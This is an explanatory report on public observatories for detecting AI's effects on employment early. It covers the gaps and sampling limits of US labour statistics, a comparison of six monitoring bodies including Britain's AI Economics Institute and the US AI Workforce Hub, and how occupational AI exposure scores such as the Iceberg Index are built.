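# Public observatories for detecting AI's effects on work and society early

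## What an AI observatory does and why official statistics run late

An AI observatory is a public body or programme that regularly collects and publishes evidence on AI's effects, which in this report means its effects on jobs and social life. It brings together material that is usually kept in separate places: estimates of which jobs AI could do, records of what people use it for, payroll data, benefit claims, surveys and reports of harm. The aim is to detect changes before they appear in official statistics, such as the unemployment rate, which national statistical agencies publish to fixed standards.

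The case for an AI observatory depends on what official statistics miss, since rich countries already measure work in detail. The US government, for example, publishes an unemployment rate every month. But Keith Sonderling, the acting US Labor Secretary, conceded in August 2026 that "the government does not have the data", as Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* reported. That is a slight overstatement, because the government holds a great deal of data on jobs. In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) reviewed the federal sources one by one for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation. She found them fragmented, often slow and hard to link to each other, and concluded that nobody can yet use them to show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labour market.

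### Exposure, adoption and displacement

Arguments about AI and jobs often confuse three quantities. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. AI adoption is the actual use of AI by a firm or worker. Displacement occurs when a job is lost or never created because AI does the work.

Accountants rank among the most exposed workers on most scales, but their exposure score doesn't show whether their firm uses AI or has displaced anyone. One accounting firm might never have bought an AI tool, so its adoption is zero. A second might use AI every day, finish each client's books in half the time and take on more clients with the same staff, so its adoption is high but it has displaced nobody. A third might do the same but stop recruiting trainees, and it is the only one of the three to have displaced anyone. Researchers have tried to improve on these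 scores with observed exposure, which counts only the tasks for which records show people using AI, but this still measures use rather than displacement.

The second half of the definition of displacement (jobs that would have been created) causes most of the measurement problems. A dismissed worker may file a benefit claim or appear in a survey as recently laid off, but when a firm decides not to create a job, there is no event to record.

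### From a changed task to the unemployment rate

If a company gives its customer service team software that answers routine queries, the first thing to change is how the staff spend their hours. No federal source tracks that from month to month. The closest is O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves, but Beech notes that its entries are updated infrequently, from an average sample of 71 observations per occupation, and that some of the material dates from 2006.

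Next, someone on the team resigns and the manager does not advertise the post, so vacancies fall, and then hires. Layoffs come later, if they come at all. A company with 100 agents that loses 15 a year to resignation and retirement can shrink by that many without laying anyone off. The unemployment rate moves last, and only if enough of the people who would have had those jobs are out of work and looking.

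Some companies go straight to layoffs, but there are reasons to expect hiring to fall first. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) suggests that cutting recruitment may be the easiest adjustment, that firms already have weak incentives to train beginners who may then leave, and that AI substitutes more readily for beginners' book knowledge than for the unwritten know-how of experienced staff. The paper offers these as possible explanations for a decline, seen in payroll records, in employment among the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI, and leaves testing them to later work.

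A hiring slowdown of this kind can go on for a long time without affecting the unemployment rate. To count as unemployed in the US, a person must have had no job in the survey week and have actively looked for one in the previous month. A graduate who cannot find a programming job and waits tables is counted as employed, and one who gives up and goes back to university is outside the labour force. A graduate without a job who keeps looking does count as unemployed. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the rate, classifies unemployed people by the last job they held, according to its *Technical Documentation*, so someone looking for a first job as a software developer is not recorded as an unemployed software developer.

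The numbers involved are also small next to the whole workforce. BLS's *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* gives an average of 129,000 software developers aged 20 to 24 in 2024, out of 161 million people in work. If a fifth of those young developers' jobs vanished and all 26,000 people affected became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.02 of a percentage point. According to *Federal Statistics* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, BLS now requires its survey to be precise enough to distinguish a monthly change of 0.3 points, or about half a million people, from chance. The slowdown would have to spread through many occupations to reach that size.

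### The main American sources

Four federal sources matter most for following the chain. The table draws mainly on Beech, but the household survey's delay comes from GAO and the collection periods come from BLS.

| Source | Frequency and delay | Occupational detail | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current Population Survey (CPS), interviews with households | Monthly, about 3 weeks | Yes, with age, but very thin for small groups | Discouraged and underemployed people, from the headline rate |
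| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), answers from employers | Monthly; collection takes about 45 days | None, industry only | Which jobs employers are opening or closing |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), answers from employers | Annual, about 6 months | The most detailed of the four | Independent contractors; changes within the year |
| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD), linked wage records | Quarterly, 4 to 6 months | None, industry only | Occupations; most independent contractors |

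The CPS, a national survey of 60,000 households, is the fastest of these and the source of the unemployment rate. Census Bureau interviewers ask about people's work in the week that includes the 12th of the month, and BLS publishes the results on the first Friday of the next month. All 14 experts and data users GAO interviewed thought the resulting jobs report was timely enough for economic policy, although some found a monthly figure too slow for sudden shocks. One pointed out that the business closures of March 2020 did not fully show up until the report published in May.

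JOLTS covers the early steps in the chain because it records openings, hires and separations. But it breaks them down by industry rather than occupation, so a fall in openings at banks could mean fewer openings for programmers, tellers or both. Its sample is also modest, at 21,000 establishments according to BLS and roughly 16,000 according to Beech. Beech adds that no single source can reliably identify when firms are reducing jobs through attrition, which is how the shrinking customer service team would first lose people.

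OEWS is more detailed but slower. It counts workers by occupation using a sample of 1.2 million establishments, so it could show a decline in paralegals specifically. But it is published once a year with a lag of about six months, so a change just after one year's count could take about eighteen months to appear in the data.

LEHD consists of administrative data, meaning records created to run a programme and reused for measurement. Employers send quarterly wage records to the states for unemployment insurance. The states pass them to the Census Bureau, which links workers to employers through Social Security numbers. Researchers can then follow one person from job to job and through spells without work, which makes LEHD by far the best federal source on what happens to displaced workers. But LEHD doesn't include occupations, so researchers can't tell a call-centre agent from an analyst at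 the same insurer. Beech reports that a growing number of states now ask employers to add details such as job titles and hours to the wage records, which would fix much of this problem if the practice spread.

Official figures also change after publication. The monthly count of jobs comes from a separate employer survey, Current Employment Statistics, which has no occupational detail. BLS revises the count as late answers arrive and again when it can check the count against the near-complete insurance records. According to GAO, BLS first reported that employers had added 187,000 jobs in July 2023, then revised the figure to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and, in February 2025, 148,000. Part of the error in these estimates comes from a model of business openings and closures that has relied on past patterns, so the largest corrections tend to follow sudden turns in the economy. An observatory should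 therefore expect the first official figures to be least reliable during the breaks with past patterns it is trying to detect.

Britain's household survey has the same weakness, but Britain has responded differently. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026), an analysis of labour and migration statistics, describes large household surveys breaking down as response rates collapse, which has forced a move to administrative data. The replacements are still labelled "in development". Payroll tax records cannot fully replace a household survey because they count only employees, while a survey can also find the self-employed and people looking for work.

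### Fewer people answer the surveys

The American surveys are losing respondents too. GAO reports that between October 2015 and September 2025 the response rate fell from 87 to 69 per cent for the household survey and from 62 to 42 per cent for the employer survey. Both rates dropped sharply at the start of the pandemic and never recovered. After the federal government shut down in the autumn of 2025, BLS cancelled the October household release, which leaves a permanent hole in the series (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*). In November the household response rate was 64 per cent, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*. The drop did not look temporary in 2026, when the Roosevelt Institute's *Thinking Longer Term While We Wait for News* described household responses since the shutdown as the lowest ever.

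Falling response rates can make survey estimates less accurate if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue, for example if they are more often out of work. Statisticians call this nonresponse bias. The studies that GAO reviewed found limited bias in the unemployment rate, although none covered the years since 2021.

A survey that reaches 64 per cent of its households, down from 87, has about a quarter fewer respondents, which alone widens its margin of error by about a sixth. BLS has loosened its standards to match. Since April 2025 it has required the survey to detect a change of 0.3 points in the national unemployment rate, up from 0.2. In the employer survey, it has cut the number of monthly estimates it aims to publish from 25,450 to 22,900, and it no longer publishes estimates for some detailed industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing.

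BLS states in *CPS Response Rates* that the household estimates remain reliable, which seems right for the national rate. But it warns that a continued decline in response rates would slowly erode the survey's ability to detect meaningful change, particularly in estimates from smaller samples. An AI observatory would be looking at those smaller samples, because nobody expects AI to affect all occupations and ages alike. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer online from 2027, though officials told GAO that funding constraints may delay the full version.

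### How small a fall could one month's data show?

Software developers aged 22 to 25 make a good test case because they work in one of the most exposed occupations and are at an age when a hiring slowdown would hurt them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted between 26 and 53 developers of that age among the 44,000 to 51,000 employed people the CPS reaches each month.

Take 40 as a typical month. A count from a random sample varies by roughly its own square root from one sample to the next, so a count of 40 has a standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth) of about 6.3 people, or 16 per cent. This is a rule of thumb, and it ignores the weighting and clustering of the real survey. BLS's *Calculating Approximate Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals for Current Population Survey Estimates* (2018) gives a formula that allows for them:

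se(x) = √[(α + βN)(x − x²/N)]

Here x is the size of the group, N is the population aged 16 and over, and α and β are constants that BLS estimates for each kind of figure. The closest published number for x is the 129,000 developers aged 20 to 24. With N at 250 million and the constants from BLS's example on unemployed men (1050.17 and 0.00000883) as a rough stand-in, the standard error is about 20,500 people, again 16 per cent of the group.

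BLS usually uses 90 per cent confidence intervals, which extend 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate. For a group estimated at 129,000, the interval is about 95,000 to 163,000.

Detecting a fall is harder because it takes two estimates, each with its own error. The CPS interviews each household eight times over sixteen months, so samples from nearby months share many of the same people. BLS's *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* advises treating two months as independent only when they are at least 17 months apart. For months that far apart, the two errors combine to √(16² + 16²), or about 22.6 per cent, and 1.645 times that is about 37 per cent. The number of young developers in the sample would have to drop from 40 to about 25 before a single month's data could show any fall at the usual confidence level. A true fall of 37 per cent would pass this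 test only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

Comparing one month with the next helps somewhat, because part of the error cancels for households surveyed in both months. The factor BLS gives for monthly changes among unemployed men lowers the threshold to about 29 per cent, and the threshold may be lower still for occupations, which are steadier. But an occupation rarely shrinks by anywhere near that much in a month.

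In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022 to September 2025. A single month of the CPS could not distinguish a fall of that size from no change. The monthly number of CPS respondents in this group ranged from 26 to 53 over those years, which is about what chance would produce if the expected number stayed at 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that month-to-month swings of 20 per cent or more were common in the CPS estimates for this and two other occupations.

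Widening the group or averaging several months would lower the threshold, but both have drawbacks. For software developers of all ages, about 2.1 million people, the same calculation gives a threshold near 9 per cent, but a rise among older developers could then hide a fall among the young. Averaging several months delays the result and improves precision less than might be expected, because many of the same people are sampled each month. In BLS's worked example on Black employment, averaging a quarter's data cuts the standard error by only 14 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for three independent samples.

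### Lead time, false alarms and attribution

Lead time is how much earlier an indicator shows a change than official statistics do. The example suggests that an observatory could gain more lead time from larger samples than from faster publication, since the CPS is already published three weeks after the period it covers. The payroll sample included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month, while the CPS included a few dozen developers of that age. A change that would take years to confirm in the CPS could show up in the payroll data within months.

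A false alarm is a warning of a change that has not happened. Anyone who had treated every 20 per cent swing in the CPS figures for young developers as a real change would have raised many false alarms.

Attribution means showing that AI, rather than something else, caused a change. A larger sample is not enough to show this. Employment of young software developers began to fall around the time ChatGPT appeared, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues also discuss other possible causes, including the slowdown after the pandemic hiring boom, higher interest rates, and a 2022 change in US tax rules that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately. They test several of these explanations and find that the pattern remains, but caution that factors other than AI may have influenced it.

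The most useful study would compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and follow the workers of both. The Census Bureau already asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI, and it holds the LEHD records of who works where and for how much. Beech reports that the bureau had not linked the two as of August 2026.

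## The public bodies that monitor AI's effects today

Six public bodies monitor AI's effects on work or have promised to. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies, opened its observatory in 2020, as did Germany's labour ministry. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, opened one in 2024, and Britain did so in June 2026. The US Labor Department has been preparing an AI Workforce Hub since July 2025, but it does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. The European Commission has so far committed only to an expert group.

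None of the six bodies began with a large employment dataset of its own, so each depends on data that others collect or agree to share.

### The three older observatories

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory is built around a database of national AI strategies, laws and programmes, which governments help to fill in. It also charts AI investment, research and demand for AI skills, partly with data from private suppliers such as LinkedIn, and tracks AI incidents reported in the news. A labour ministry could use it to see what other countries have tried. It would learn less about job displacement, because the data on demand for AI skills show where firms are recruiting people to build or use AI but leave out the jobs they have stopped advertising.

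The OECD has collected original evidence on AI at work through a separate programme, partly funded by the German labour ministry. In early 2022, its researchers surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing across seven countries. The survey predates ChatGPT, and a single round can't measure change over time.

The ILO's Observatory on AI and Work in the Digital Economy covers the number of jobs, algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or rates people's work), platform work such as ride-hailing, and the handling of workers' personal data. The ILO's best-known contribution on AI and jobs is a global index of each occupation's exposure to generative AI, meaning how far the technology could affect it. The ILO is the only one of the six organisations whose governing bodies give unions a vote, alongside governments and employers' organisations.

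Germany's labour ministry put its observatory inside its own think tank on digital work. Its job was to follow AI in workplaces and society, support research and advise the ministry. It also worked with the agencies that run benefits and job placement on guidelines for their own use of AI. The observatory is the closest precedent for the British institute, which the British government calls the first government-backed institute of its kind in the world, a claim that is right only if an observatory inside a ministry counts as a different kind.

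### Britain's institute inside government

The AI Economics Institute is a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026). Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. Its functions are to gather evidence on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth in Britain, and to develop models and scenarios of where those effects could lead. It took over DSIT's Future of Work Unit and its access to LinkedIn data, and has agreements with AI developers and large employers.

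The government modelled the AI Economics Institute on its AI Security Institute, a part of DSIT that tests advanced AI models. Ministers wanted both to be small teams of civil servants and outside specialists, with enough autonomy to work quickly. According to its prospectus (AI Economics Institute, 2026), the new institute is at the centre of government because it will concentrate on work that can best be done there and leave the rest to universities and companies.

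The most obvious of these advantages is access to data. Employers report to HMRC, the tax authority, each time they pay their staff, so the government already holds pay records for nearly every employee in the country. An institute co-owned by the Treasury is in a good position to ask for them. But so far the commitment is only to work with HMRC and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to "explore" what data they could make available. Like the American wage records, the pay records also do not include occupations.

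Because the institute is inside government, its research agenda is meant to follow the decisions that ministers face, whereas a university team might produce an excellent study of a question that no official is deciding. The institute also plans dashboards on AI adoption and economic effects for use across departments.

Government departments, not the institute, set policy, so the institute can report that entry-level hiring has fallen without having to recommend a hiring subsidy, and ministers can reject a subsidy without disputing the figures. The drawback is that neither founding document requires departments to respond to the institute's findings.

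The bigger weakness is that the government will choose what outsiders see, since the institute will publish "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. One of its owners is responsible for economic growth and the other for the AI industry, so both have reasons to prefer good news. Even an honest selection would weaken early warning, because if the institute published nothing about junior jobs for six months, readers couldn't tell whether nothing had changed or officials had withheld a worrying result. The ONS avoids this by announcing its release dates in advance, so a missing release would be obvious. The institute could do the same for its dashboards without leaving government.

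The institute's funding has grown faster than its public output on AI's effect on graduate and entry-level jobs. In November 2026 the Labour MP Catherine Fookes asked what the government was doing to monitor this effect. In UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, replied by pointing to an additional £23 million for the institute in the Budget, an AI Taskforce launched in July and several training schemes. He gave no figures for these jobs and no date for publishing any.

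### Britain's first assessment of the evidence

The Future of Work Unit published its first assessment before the institute absorbed the unit. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026), published in January, reviewed existing studies and concluded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

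The IMF estimates that around 70 per cent of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with around 60 per cent in the US. It considers AI more likely to help than to replace 35 per cent of all British workers, for instance because a person has to take responsibility for the decision. For another 32 per cent, AI may be more able to take over the tasks. The assessment cautions that researchers have not extensively checked such indices against what later happened to jobs.

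In mid-2025, only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and fewer than a third of employees used it in firms that had adopted it. Among firms with 250 or more staff, 36 per cent had adopted AI. If the share of employees using it was also below a third in these large firms, at most about one in eight of their workers was using AI that the firm had adopted.

The evidence on hiring was mixed. One study of British job postings found that occupations one standard deviation higher on an exposure scale had 3.9 per cent fewer postings. The gap became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but postings returned to their original levels after around 20 months. A McKinsey analysis found a larger and apparently longer-lasting gap. Between 2022 and 2025, adverts fell by 38 per cent for highly exposed occupations and by 21 per cent for the least exposed.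 The assessment reports both results without reconciling them. The difference matters for an observatory because a temporary fall calls for a different response from a lasting one.

The most striking figure was a 44 per cent drop during 2024 in the number of 16 to 24-year-olds working in computer programming. The assessment rightly notes that this can't be attributed directly to AI, and that hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025. It does not discuss sample size. DSIT's employment estimates come from a household survey, so much of one year's change in a group this narrow could be due to chance. The American figures for young developers have the same problem.

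Two other studies found little or no effect. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab examined 33 months of US data and found that the mix of occupations was not changing faster than in earlier technological transitions. They suggested that higher interest rates might better explain the weak hiring in exposed occupations, since rates began to rise before generative AI was widely available and affected many of the same industries. A Danish study using detailed records found that adopting AI had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours, even among daily users.

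The assessment concluded that the hiring evidence was suggestive but did not establish AI as the cause. This was fair, because the studies mostly measured exposure to AI rather than adoption. But only three of the assessment's 21 footnotes cite British government statistics. Most of the others cite academic, company or international research, so the government was largely learning what outsiders already knew.

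The unit planned to follow six groups of indicators:

- what AI systems can do
- how widely firms and people use them
- how jobs and hiring are changing
- which places and groups are affected
- the wider economy, including wages and the tax base
- the creation of new jobs and roles

New jobs are easy to neglect, but an observatory that counted only the jobs AI removes would report a loss even if the economy were creating just as many. In January the unit had not settled the specific measures, and it made publication of regular updates "subject to agreement across government", so the institute inherited the question of who decides what to publish.

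### The American hub

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Labor Department to lead a sustained federal effort to evaluate AI's effect on workers, together with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The resulting AI Workforce Hub is supposed to publish recurring analyses to inform workforce and education policy, and to plan for a range of scenarios. In April 2026 Taylor Stockton, the department's chief innovation officer, said that the hub would go public in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In July the U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners but still described the hub in the future tense. In August Keith Sonderling told Axios that the department would make the findings public. There has been no sign of a launch since.

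Officials have also described the hub in quite different ways. Stockton presented it as a portal for government and private data that would become "the central source of truth" on AI and work. The hub's own page calls it a research and development lab. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* describes it as a resource centre that offers AI literacy tools and hiring guidance. The department could open a resource centre quickly, and in February it launched a general portal of 42 existing datasets. Producing new evidence from private records would take much longer, because someone has to negotiate access, check the data and make job titles comparable across companies.

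The hub would rely on voluntary contributions. The founding partners include large employers such as Walmart, Amazon and PepsiCo, but many of the others sell AI, recruitment, payroll or training services. No union is on the list, although Stockton told FedScoop that unions are a "really important stakeholder". The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* warns that the results could be misleading if participating companies don't represent the wider economy, or if firms making sensitive workforce changes decline to share data.

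The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025, would legally require the Labor Department to set up the hub, let it hire AI experts and add questions about AI to federal surveys, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported. The department would also have to monitor how workers move between the jobs AI affects. Companies would still share data on their AI use voluntarily, though they would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. At a Senate hearing on the bill in July 2026, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions so that different sources would measure the same thing. Such definitions would be useful even if the hub never opened, since researchers can't check one survey against another if the two define "using AI" differently.

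Two of the hub's founding partners have since proposed something very similar to it. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the chipmaker Nvidia ran a joint task force on AI and the future of work. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) covered the task force's final report on 2 December. The task force recommended a data partnership on AI and the labour market, which BLS would run under the Labor Department. The partnership would combine federal, state, business and education data on AI adoption, hiring and wages. The recommendation suggests that the hub is not already doing this.

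### The European Commission's expert group

The European plan is at an earlier stage. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that, in a recent review of its social policy, the Commission committed to a high-level expert group. The group would develop scenarios for AI's long-term effect on the labour market and identify better tools for "monitoring, early warning, foresight and anticipation". It would therefore advise on how to build a warning system that another body would have to run.

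Goodger and Wierzbicka want a permanent counterpart to the British institute, which would publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. They draw on a workshop that the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute held in Brussels in June 2026, where economists, civil servants and civil society groups ranked possible indicators. The participants gave priority to:

- vacancies for junior jobs
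- AI exposure and adoption by occupation
- changes in firms' structure that AI has caused
- the share of national income that goes to labour

The number of junior vacancies could change early, for the reasons given in the previous section. The labour share is likely to change much later, and it would be hard to attribute that change to AI.

They would put the new body in the Commission's employment directorate and have it work with the EU's AI Office. Britain's institute, by contrast, belongs to the finance and technology ministries, and not to the Department for Work and Pensions, whose minister answered Fookes. An employment ministry has its own biases, but it is less likely than a technology ministry to see a finding of job losses as bad publicity for its own work.

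### The six bodies compared

The table describes the German observatory as the ministry founded it in 2020.

| Body | Mandate | Data | Power to demand data | Publication | Who controls it | Link to decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD AI Policy Observatory | Follow AI policy and trends | National policies; private data on skills; incidents | None | Rolling website updates | OECD staff, under member governments | Advice to governments |
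| ILO observatory | Study AI and digital work | ILO research; exposure index | None | Papers, no fixed schedule | ILO staff, under governments, employers and unions | Informs debates on labour standards |
| German AI observatory | Follow AI in work and society | Mostly existing and supported research | None | Reports and projects | Labour ministry | Advises the ministry |
| UK AI Economics Institute | Evidence, models and scenarios | LinkedIn and company data; access to tax and survey records under discussion | None in its founding documents | "Selected analysis", no set schedule | Treasury and DSIT | Research follows policy questions; does not set policy |
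| US AI Workforce Hub | Evaluate AI's effect on workers | Federal data plus contributions from partners (planned) | None; voluntary | Recurring analyses (promised) | Labor Department | Meant to inform workforce and education policy |
| European Commission expert group | Scenarios and monitoring tools | None yet | None announced | Not yet decided | Commission | Would advise the Commission |

Like observatories that have no legal power to demand data, BLS relies largely on voluntary responses for its main surveys of households and employers, though the ONS can legally require businesses to answer some of its surveys. But BLS selects a sample to represent the country, while an observatory that relies on volunteers gets data only from the companies that come forward.

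### Collecting evidence and compiling it

Most of these bodies gather studies and figures that statistical agencies, universities and companies have already produced, and draw overall conclusions from them. The OECD also collected new data in its 2022 survey. The British institute intends to produce new evidence by running its own studies of what happens when firms adopt AI, and the American hub would do so if it obtained company records that nobody had analysed before.

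Compiling studies is useful when they disagree. A minister who saw only the McKinsey figures, or only the Danish study, would be badly misled, and the January assessment presented them together. But a compilation can't give an early warning, because it always appears later than its sources. The assessment came out on 28 January 2026, with business adoption figures from July 2025 and job-loss figures that ran to August. By then the ONS had already published employment estimates up to November, so the assessment lagged behind official statistics.

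There is also a risk of counting the same evidence several times. The British assessment cites the American payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and an EU body would almost certainly cite it too. If three observatories each report a decline among young workers based on that study, their reports still rest on a single finding.

New data would solve both problems only if it arrived on a schedule. A one-off study can establish that AI caused a past change, which is very useful, but it gives the observatory no new data the following month. The regular indicators in the British prospectus are closer to what is needed for early warning.

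### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

On 1 August 2025, BLS reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the data. According to Axios, economists across the political spectrum warned that political interference could undermine confidence in the figures.

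The revision was large but not suspicious in itself, since BLS revises every monthly count as late responses arrive. The commissioner would also find it hard to rig the numbers, because career staff compile them and the commissioner sees them only once they are final.

BLS then went a year without a confirmed head. The president first nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, to succeed McEntarfer, but the White House withdrew the nomination. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist. He told senators that the public needs to know that science, not politics, drives the agency's decisions.

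Accounts differ on why BLS has a credibility problem. Sonderling blames a large downward revision, published after the 2024 election, which showed that job growth under President Biden had been weaker than first reported. He has promised more openness about how revisions work. The economists who objected to the firing worried about what happens to an agency whose head can lose the job over an unwelcome number. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. Better explanations and larger samples would help with the revisions but would not protect the next commissioner, whom the president can remove despite the four-year term set by law.

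An AI observatory would face the same pressure, probably with weaker protection. A government that has staked its reputation on AI would not welcome a report that AI is closing off entry-level jobs, and officials who remember August 2025 might wait for another quarter's data before publishing one. That delay could use up most of the lead time that early warning is meant to provide.

Political control also makes reassuring findings less credible, which may be the more immediate problem. Sonderling has said publicly that he expects AI to augment jobs and create new ones. If a hub in his department reported no sign of displacement, the finding would match his prediction, and people who were already worried would have little reason to believe it, even if it were correct.

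Full independence also has a drawback, because a statistical agency that keeps its distance from ministers is less likely to be working on the question they have to decide next month. One way to address this is to have the statistical agency produce the indicators and release them on dates fixed in advance, while a body like the British institute interprets them for ministers. The American task force's plan to have BLS operate the data partnership would partly do this, but BLS is part of the Labor Department, so the arrangement would be only as independent as BLS is.

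## Exposure scores and records of actual AI use

Official surveys reach too few people to follow every occupation closely, so an observatory has to choose which ones to watch. Exposure scores and usage records can both guide that choice. Usage records come from the companies that run the AI models and show what people already ask AI to do.

### How to build an exposure score

Most scores start from O*NET's task lists for around 800 occupations. Researchers rate every task by how far AI could do it, multiply each rating by the share of working time the task takes, and add up the results:

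exposure = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here w is a task's share of working time and r is its rating. Researchers have taken ratings from panels of experts, the text of patents and AI's results on standard tests. On one widely used scale, from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a large language model (LLM, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) could at least halve the time it takes. It scores 0.5 if the LLM would need extra software to do so, such as a link to a company's records, and 0 otherwise (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026, *Labor market impacts of AI*).

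The table scores an invented job, a claims clerk at an insurance company, under two rules. The first gives half weight to tasks that need extra software, as Eloundou and colleagues do. The second gives those tasks no weight because the insurer has not built the software.

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Points, extra software counts half | Points, extra software counts zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
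| Answer customers' letters | 20% | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Write notes on each claim | 10% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Check claims against the insurer's records | 40% | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Enter payments in the accounts system | 20% | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Inspect damaged property | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure score | 100% | | 60% | 30% |

Suppose a teacher spends 45 per cent of the week marking homework and planning lessons, which an LLM could speed up without extra software, and the rest in the classroom, where it can't help. The teacher scores 45 per cent under both rules, so the clerk is more exposed than the teacher under the first rule and less exposed under the second. The first rule suits an industry that is connecting AI to its systems, and the second suits one whose staff have only a chatbot.

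A rating of 1 means only that the task would take half as long or less, so even the higher score would not mean that 60 per cent of claims clerks could lose their jobs. Under the second rule, the insurer would save at least 15 per cent of the clerk's hours, which it might use to clear a backlog.

Ratings also go out of date. For a rating of 1, Eloundou and colleagues assumed an LLM that could read 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts, which was reasonable in early 2023. Many studies still use their scale, including the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) point out that the ratings also change with the AI model that researchers use to assign them.

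Scores of this kind have a mixed record. Massenkoff and McCrory describe a prominent attempt to measure which jobs companies could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

### The Iceberg Index and Tennessee

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) rated skills instead of tasks. The team came from MIT, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Utah's AI policy office and the North Carolina legislature, among others. They listed more than 13,000 AI tools and had an LLM infer which skills each tool could perform. They gave the LLM 600 occupations as examples, held back 300 to check its answers, and reviewed the results by hand. A skill counts as automatable if an LLM could use an existing tool to do the relevant work. The index weights skills by importance and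 by the wages of the people who use them, so it measures a share of pay, not of jobs.

For computing and technology occupations, the exposed skills are worth 2.2 per cent of all US wages, or about $211 billion. The same method applied to administrative, financial and professional work gives 11.7 per cent, or about $1.2 trillion. Chopra and colleagues describe the smaller figure as visible AI adoption and the larger one as the hidden mass of the iceberg. This is misleading because both figures estimate what AI could do, not how much people use it. The larger figure is about five times the smaller because it covers a wider set of occupations.

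The Iceberg Index's 11.7 per cent is compatible with the IMF's much higher estimate of around 60 per cent for the US. The IMF counts every worker in an occupation that AI could affect, while the Iceberg Index counts only the pay attached to the exposed skills.

Chopra and colleagues checked the index in two ways. First, they showed that 85 per cent of common career moves are between occupations with similar skills on their measure. This supports their description of occupations but is not evidence about what AI can do. Second, they sorted states into three groups by exposure, and again by recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The two groupings matched for 69 per cent of states, compared with about a third expected by chance. But this test used only the 2.2 per cent index. Claude's users are heavily concentrated in computing, so it is unsurprising that states with many computing jobs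 use it more. Nobody has yet checked the 11.7 per cent figure against adoption.

They also report that GDP, income and unemployment each explain less than 5 per cent of the differences between states on the wider index, and take this as proof that a new measure is needed. The result shows that the index measures something different from those three indicators, but not that what it measures will affect jobs.

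Tennessee was an early adopter of the index. The State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025) reports that the state released the first action plan of its AI Advisory Council in November 2025, after the council had submitted it to the governor and legislative leaders. MIT Media Lab, which developed the index, writes in *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) that the state "formally adopted" it in the plan as the framework for monitoring AI's effect on its workforce. By that account, Tennessee has agreed only to monitor. MIT Media Lab mentions no index level that would require the state to act and no spending that depends on the index.

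The index could still influence where Tennessee spends its training money. The state scores only 1.3 per cent on the technology index but 11.6 per cent on the wider one, largely because its factories and supply chains employ many administrative staff. A training plan focused on assembly-line robots would leave out these workers.

The score is much less suited to monitoring AI's effects. Chopra and colleagues say it does not predict job losses or when firms will adopt AI, and they compare it to a map of earthquake risk. A rise in Tennessee's score to 15 per cent would mean that AI tools could do more of the state's office work, but the score would not change if every insurer in Nashville stopped hiring clerks.

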